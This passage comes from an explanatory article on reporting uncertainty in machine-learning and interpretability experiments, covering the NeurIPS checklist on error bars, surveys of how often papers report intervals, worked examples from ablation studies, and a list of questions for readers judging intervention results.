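| C | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 (1.36 to 1.84) | 0.5 |

This version supports a claim about these three networks on this kind of prompt, but not one about the average drop for the design.

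### What NeurIPS asks for

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Question 7 is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. The guidelines also tell them to:

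- state which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the train/test split, the initialisation or the overall run;
- explain the method of calculation and its assumptions;
- make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

Authors can also answer no. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) gives excessive computing cost as an example of a proper justification.

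These guidelines would catch some of the faults in the weak report, since the team would have to name the source of variation and the method. But a team could still answer yes after describing its interval as "a normal approximation over 300 drops", because it wouldn't have to show that the source of variation matches the claim. The examples of variation come from training and testing models, so they don't mention templates or the texts used to fit a steering vector. Question 7 doesn't cover effect sizes, matched controls or the search for a component.

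If authors haven't verified that their errors are normal, the guidelines recommend a "2-sigma" error bar over a stated 96% confidence interval. This can mislead readers when there are few networks. With three networks, a bar extending two standard errors either side of the estimated mean would contain the true mean only about 82% of the time, even if the effects were normally distributed, but many readers would take it for a 95% interval.

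The checklist's statistical guidance has grown since NeurIPS (2021) introduced it. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep", recalling that the 2021 version had a single line about error bars. Recht does accept that it is worth checking whether a result is stable across random seeds.

### How often papers report uncertainty

An older review by Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS* (the conference's name at the time), gives an idea of practice before the checklist. They examined 121 papers from 2017 that proposed new methods of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They found confidence intervals in 32% of the papers, but none explained the calculation or cited a source for it. Only 3% formally compared the new method with an alternative, for example with a significance test.

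More recently, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The earlier review covered different kinds of papers and counted different things, so comparing the two doesn't show that reporting has become worse since 2017. Reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, so the 16.0% is approximate.

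In medical imaging, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that over half of the papers at a major 2023 conference reported no uncertainty in performance. Among the papers that did, 12% of those on classifying images and 1% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) gave confidence intervals, while about half of each kind gave a standard deviation.

None of these reviews counts intervals in intervention studies. The closest is *Position*, which checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions that allow a measured effect to identify a mechanism. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant. The coders found no section on these assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could easily have missed one. A smaller audit of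 ten papers is better evidence because it searched the main text. It also found no such section, though six papers partly discussed their assumptions. The ten papers were deliberately selected, so they don't show how common the omission is.

The audit recommends that authors list each assumption and state what finding would count against it. This would be useful to add to the template above, because a precise interval around a patching effect is not evidence that the patch worked through the proposed mechanism.

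### Stating what an interval covers

A sentence or two is often enough to tell readers what variation an interval covers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies whether a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data the teacher generated. It reports t intervals over five fine-tuning seeds. A new seed changes the starting values of the weights added for fine-tuning and the order of the data, but all five runs share the teacher's data set, so readers know that the intervals don't cover the effect of generating new data.

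Quantities computed exactly, rather than estimated by sampling, need no confidence interval. He et al. distinguish between the two kinds and disclose that they ran each of their live tests of language models only once.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either B or C. The outcome was how much the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs changed, for example from 50 to 150. The symbols came in four orders: Bs first, Cs first, alternating, or random.

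The first three orders each allow only one prompt for each number of Bs. Running that prompt again gives no information about other prompts, so Li and colleagues report no interval over prompts for these orders. In one comparison, they scored their search method and a simpler one on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their method scored higher by 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031 with the fixed orders, and by 0.039 with random order (95% interval 0.015 to 0.065). The table has dashes for the three missing intervals, with a note that a dash "does not denote zero uncertainty". They add that the random-order interval holds the selected heads fixed and does not support conclusions about independently pretrained models.

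They took the same care with a permutation test, repeating the whole search 99 times with shuffled labels. No shuffled search matched the real result, so the p-value was 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 repetitions. They add that the true probability of a match could be as high as 3.7%, the upper limit of its 95% interval.

Li and colleagues' most striking result is less well supported. Ablating eight heads that they had found using only symbols lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads from the same layers. The control is good, but they acknowledge that neither figure has the bootstrap interval their own criterion required. A second experiment, with more topics and higher numerical precision, gave drops of 7.4 points in the same model and 8.6 and 4.9 points in two others. The effect is therefore unlikely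 to be a fluke, but its size remains uncertain.

The paper also shows why a percentage should be reported with the raw effect. According to the abstract, ablation removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the response to the symbol counts. With the Bs first, it removed 90.6% of a response of 0.239 logits, and with random order it removed 86.6% of a response of 3.184 logits. The percentages are close, but the second reduction is nearly 13 times as large in logits. Readers can calculate this because the main results table includes the original responses.

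### Questions for a reader

The order of these questions matters, because a narrow interval can't rescue a claim that fails one of the early ones.

1. Is the claim about one network or many? Be wary if the abstract is about "language models" or "transformers" but the methods describe a single network.
2. What exactly did the researchers change? "We ablated the head" is incomplete without a replacement value, as is a steering strength without the length of the vector.
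3. How large is the effect in its original units? A problem is likely if the paper gives only a d, a p-value or a percentage, with no value for the intact network.
4. Would another outcome give the same answer? Look for a probability or accuracy that starts near 0% or 100%, with no logit difference beside it.
5. How much does a similar intervention on another target do? The weakest papers compare the result only with the intact network, and others rely on a single random direction.
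6. How did the researchers find the component? If the paper doesn't mention separate prompts for the final estimate, or how many candidates they searched, the effect is probably too large.
7. What is the divisor of a standardised effect? "Cohen's d" without a formula is a bad sign, and a value above 10 usually means that the divisor is tiny.
8. Does the interval belong to the estimate beside it? It doesn't if the estimate lies outside it. An estimate far from the middle also needs an explanation, although intervals for ratios and rates can be lopsided.
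9. What does the interval resample? Suspect pseudoreplication if n equals the number of networks times the number of prompts, or if many prompts share a few templates.
10. Do the separate networks agree? An average over three seeds without the three values may hide one network that behaves differently.
11. Does a claim of no effect come with a margin? The usual giveaway is "no significant difference" next to a wide interval, or no interval at all.
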